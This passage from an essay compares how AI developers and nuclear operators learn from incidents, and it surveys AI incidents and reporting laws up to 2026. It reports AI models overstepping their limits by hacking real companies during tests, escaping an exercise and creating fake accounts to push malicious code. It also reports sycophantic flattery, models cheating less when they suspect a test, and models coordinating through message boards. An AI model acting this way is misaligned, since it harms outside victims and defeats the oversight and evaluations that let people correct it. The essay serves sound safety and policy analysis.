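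Such records would show what a model did, but not necessarily why. Soviet engineers could trace the rod effect to the water beneath each displacer. AI developers train models instead of designing each part, and often cannot trace a model's behavior to a similarly specific cause.

Corrections are also harder to verify in an AI system than in a reactor, because a capable AI system may recognise a test and behave well until it is over, whereas a control rod behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. To use invented numbers, suppose developers think there is a 50 per cent chance that they have fixed a fault. If the fault would normally appear in 90 per cent of tests, one clean result raises their confidence to 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91 per cent. If the system can hide the fault in 90 per cent of tests, the same result raises it to only 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9), or about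 53 per cent. A quiet period after a correction is therefore weaker evidence for AI than for a reactor.

AI may also differ from nuclear power in how many warnings precede a disaster. Corcoran's rule of thumb assumes that near misses far outnumber accidents. *If Anyone Builds It* questions whether AI risk grows smoothly, because a system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet. After Chernobyl, engineers could still repair the other RBMK reactors. If a single AI failure could kill everyone, as *Warning shots* argues, people would have to learn from weaker signals beforehand.

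## AI incidents and incident reporting up to 2026

Between 2022 and 2026, AI developers had several chances to learn from small failures before larger ones. These failures did far less harm than a reactor accident. Much of the evidence comes from the companies themselves, but it is usually possible to tell whether the response stopped at noticing the problem, analysing it, passing on the findings or correcting it.

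### Complaints about Bing before its release

On 23 November 2022, a week before ChatGPT launched, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum about a chatbot named Sydney. One of its replies was "you are irrelevant and doomed", according to Fortune (2023). In February 2023 Microsoft released a preview of its Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot, and journalists soon received similar replies. The programmer Simon Willison found the old complaint and wrote that the complaint described all the same misbehaviour (Willison, 2023).

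Microsoft had known about the problem. The Star (2023) reported that it had spent months tuning its models to fix aggressive replies, and a spokesperson told Futurism that Sydney was an old code name for a feature based on earlier models. The response therefore failed at the correction stage. Microsoft could reasonably hope that a newer, retuned model would behave better, but it could easily have checked by repeating the conversations that users had posted. After the release it limited the length of chats, because long ones were more likely to go wrong.

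### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

Willison (2025) called OpenAI's first explanation "relatively thin" but compared the second, published on 2 May, to a good post-mortem of a service outage. In the second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy that could have supported the testers' unease, and it released the new version. It thought a training change that gave more weight to users' thumbs-up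 and thumbs-down ratings had probably caused the sycophancy.

Testers had noticed the warning, but OpenAI did not analyse it properly before the release. A nuclear risk model that omits floods can mislead in a similar way, because its favourable figures look complete. OpenAI said it would now treat such behaviour in its AI models as a reason to block a release, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement rather than a measurement. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) summarises the lesson as testing a model's personality like any other safety risk.

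Outsiders cannot check how strongly the testers objected. Still, the account is fairly credible because it embarrasses the company that wrote it, and competitors could read it a week after the failure.

### The hacking incidents of 2026

The two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking an internal test of their hacking skills. OpenAI had relaxed the models' safeguards for the test and believed the environment was isolated, according to *OpenAI Says Its Technology Acted on Its Own* (Maxwell, 2026). The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on the test.

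*A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, lists similar cases that other developers then disclosed. Anthropic's models had hacked three organisations during tests, and a Meta model had hacked another company. Irregular, a security start-up that ran tests for several of these developers, traced Meta's case to a problem in the test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A nuclear engineer would call this a common-cause failure, because one contractor's mistake had affected two competitors.

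Google's Gemini model hacked three companies in May, two months before the Hugging Face incident. Google disclosed this only after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. If Google knew at the time, OpenAI could have learned from a prompt warning that a model under test might attack real businesses. The warning could have helped even if OpenAI's systems had a different technical fault.

OpenAI also had a precursor event. On 18 June, one of its agents infiltrated a public website for Australian health statistics, although the government said the agent had not obtained personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to disclose the intrusion. OpenAI may have been slow to detect it, or may have detected it early and delayed telling Australia.

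### What the incidents led to

In August, OpenAI announced that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and that it had paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security. By the end of September, it had delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. It had also paused the training of its most advanced models after finding that its agents had used several US government websites in unexpected ways. These were substantial corrections, but they were voluntary, and OpenAI could decide when to resume.

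In September 2026 California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI that month and then subpoenaed the company. In November he sued it, arguing that its lack of safeguards had led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026).

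The federal response was milder. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes companies starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework from President Donald Trump, although the Federal Trade Commission was also reportedly investigating OpenAI and other developers.

By contrast, the earlier escape that Anthropic described in its 244-page document led to almost nothing outside the company. The Hugging Face incident had an identifiable victim, which may explain the difference. Secrecy cannot explain it, because Anthropic had published the document.

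### An incident that investigators studied in public

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 a hacking exercise and deliberately allowed it internet access. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people or organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no real-world harm.

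AISI published an incident report on 4 August and improved its security and monitoring. It also asked why the model had acted as it did. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) treats this as a separate question from why the test environment had allowed the model to act that way. Anthropic carried out its own analysis, and both analyses appeared on 23 October.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the exercise in a simulation for AISI's analysis, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other developers showed similar behaviour, though less prominently.

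Of the AI cases described here, this one most closely resembles the French response to Blayais. The investigators repaired the part that had failed, looked for a deeper cause and checked whether other models shared it. AISI was investigating its own mistake, which is a reason for some caution, but Anthropic's parallel study and the published report make its findings easier to check. The investigators could secure the test environment within weeks, but it is much harder to tell whether anyone has corrected the models.

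### Whether later models improved

According to *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Mythos 5.2 was less likely to leave its permitted environment in controlled tests. This looks like a correction within months of the July incident, but AISI and Anthropic already disagreed about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better because of improved training or because they were aware of being tested (XenoSpectrum, *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code*, 2026).

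The second explanation has become harder to rule out. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96 per cent of cases in one test, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation of its behaviour. Because considering the possibility does not necessarily change what a model does, Anthropic also examined the model's internal workings, and judged that awareness of a test had influenced a concrete choice in 43 per cent of its audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 per cent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not estimate whether this influence made the model look better or worse, or by how much.

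A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that invited cheating, with or without a line saying that the environment measured their behaviour. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, cheated in 34 per cent of runs without the line and 7 per cent with it. The line made almost no difference for Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 per cent of runs without it and 53 per cent with it.

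The post calls its findings very tentative, and they concern only one task. Fable 5.2 also cheated less than Fable 5.1 without the extra line, so some of the improvement may be real. But the numbers show how awareness could distort a comparison. Let *a* be the share of tests that a model recognises:

Measured rate = *a* × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − *a*) × (rate when it does not)

Suppose a model cheats in 7 per cent of the tests it recognises and 34 per cent of those it does not. If it recognises half its tests, it will cheat in 20.5 per cent of all tests. If a later version recognises nine in ten, it will cheat in 9.7 per cent. The measured rate has more than halved, although the model would cheat as often as before whenever it did not suspect a test.

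Believing it was in a test may have made Mythos 5 more dangerous in the AISI incident, where it attacked real people while reasoning that they were part of a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation.

### What developers must report

By late 2026 the European Union and three American states had laws on reporting serious AI incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists the states as California, New York and Illinois. The table compares the EU law and the two best-known state laws with voluntary databases.

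| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Who receives reports | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | No general duty to publish reports |
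| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An anonymised yearly summary, starting in 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Yearly reports by the new office |
| Voluntary databases | Operating | Anyone | None | Nearly everything |

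The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as a death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property. The code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply, sets reporting deadlines of 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. A hack like the one at Hugging Face would probably fall under the 5-day deadline, at least if the model was already on the European market. The Act also requires incident reports for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, but legislators have postponed the rules for these systems until at least December 2027.

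California officials concluded that the Hugging Face hack fell below the threshold for a report under the state's AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, and a California State Assembly analysis puts the threshold for a catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hugging Face billed OpenAI $100 million, a tenth of the damage threshold. INES has a similar limitation, which is why the flooded pump house at Madras received a rating of 0.

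Reports under the Californian law are confidential, and the first yearly summary is not due until 2027, so the public cannot yet tell how many developers have submitted reports. The summaries may also contain little about causes. According to the text of the law on the legal website Counsel Stack, the state's form must have fields for the date of an incident, why it qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally. It does not need fields for the cause or for what the developer has changed.

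Developers must also send California summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, according to a copy of the bill published by the law firm Sidley. The summaries could reveal a danger before it causes an incident, but they are also confidential. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects California's choices in carrying out the law to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad.

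Voluntary databases are far more open. The AI Incident Database, run by a non-profit organisation, and a monitor run by the OECD collect cases mostly from news reports, so they are useful for studying incidents that are already public. They could not have warned anyone about Google's three hacks while only Google and its contractor might have known of them.

### Comparison with nuclear reporting

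American nuclear plants must report many faults that harmed nobody, and regulators then estimate how close each one came to damaging a core. The AI laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. California makes one important exception by requiring developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception does not cover deception in tests designed to provoke it, which is understandable because developers run such tests constantly and would send the state too many reports. But engineers found the control rod flaw of 1983 in tests, so a nuclear reporting rule that excluded test results would have missed it.

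OpenAI has asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor new models during training and testing for potentially serious incidents, such as a model breaking into computer systems. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, notes that the company had lobbied against the law a year earlier, and cites an expert who thought tougher rules might protect OpenAI's lead by raising competitors' costs. Even if both are true, the proposal would address the gap that the July incident exposed.

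Nuclear operators exchange event reports through WANO, even though some of them compete. None of these AI laws requires a government to pass a developer's findings to its rivals. Several leading developers agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and vulnerabilities through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, but they decide what to share. Much of what competitors learned in 2026 came from voluntary disclosures, such as AISI's incident report and an August talk in which OpenAI staff revealed that the company's models had cooperated through message boards.

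Authorities also differ in their power to order a correction. A nuclear regulator can shut down a plant. In August 2026, the European Commission gained a comparable power to require a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model from the market. California's law lets the attorney general seek fines from developers that break the reporting rules, but it gives no official the power to order a developer to repair a dangerous model. Bonta's lawsuit might indirectly force a repair if a court orders changes.

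Gangwar (2026) recalls in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that US government directives have already taken Anthropic models off the market. The directives were issued under export controls, which let officials act quickly but did not require them to publish an analysis that other developers could use.
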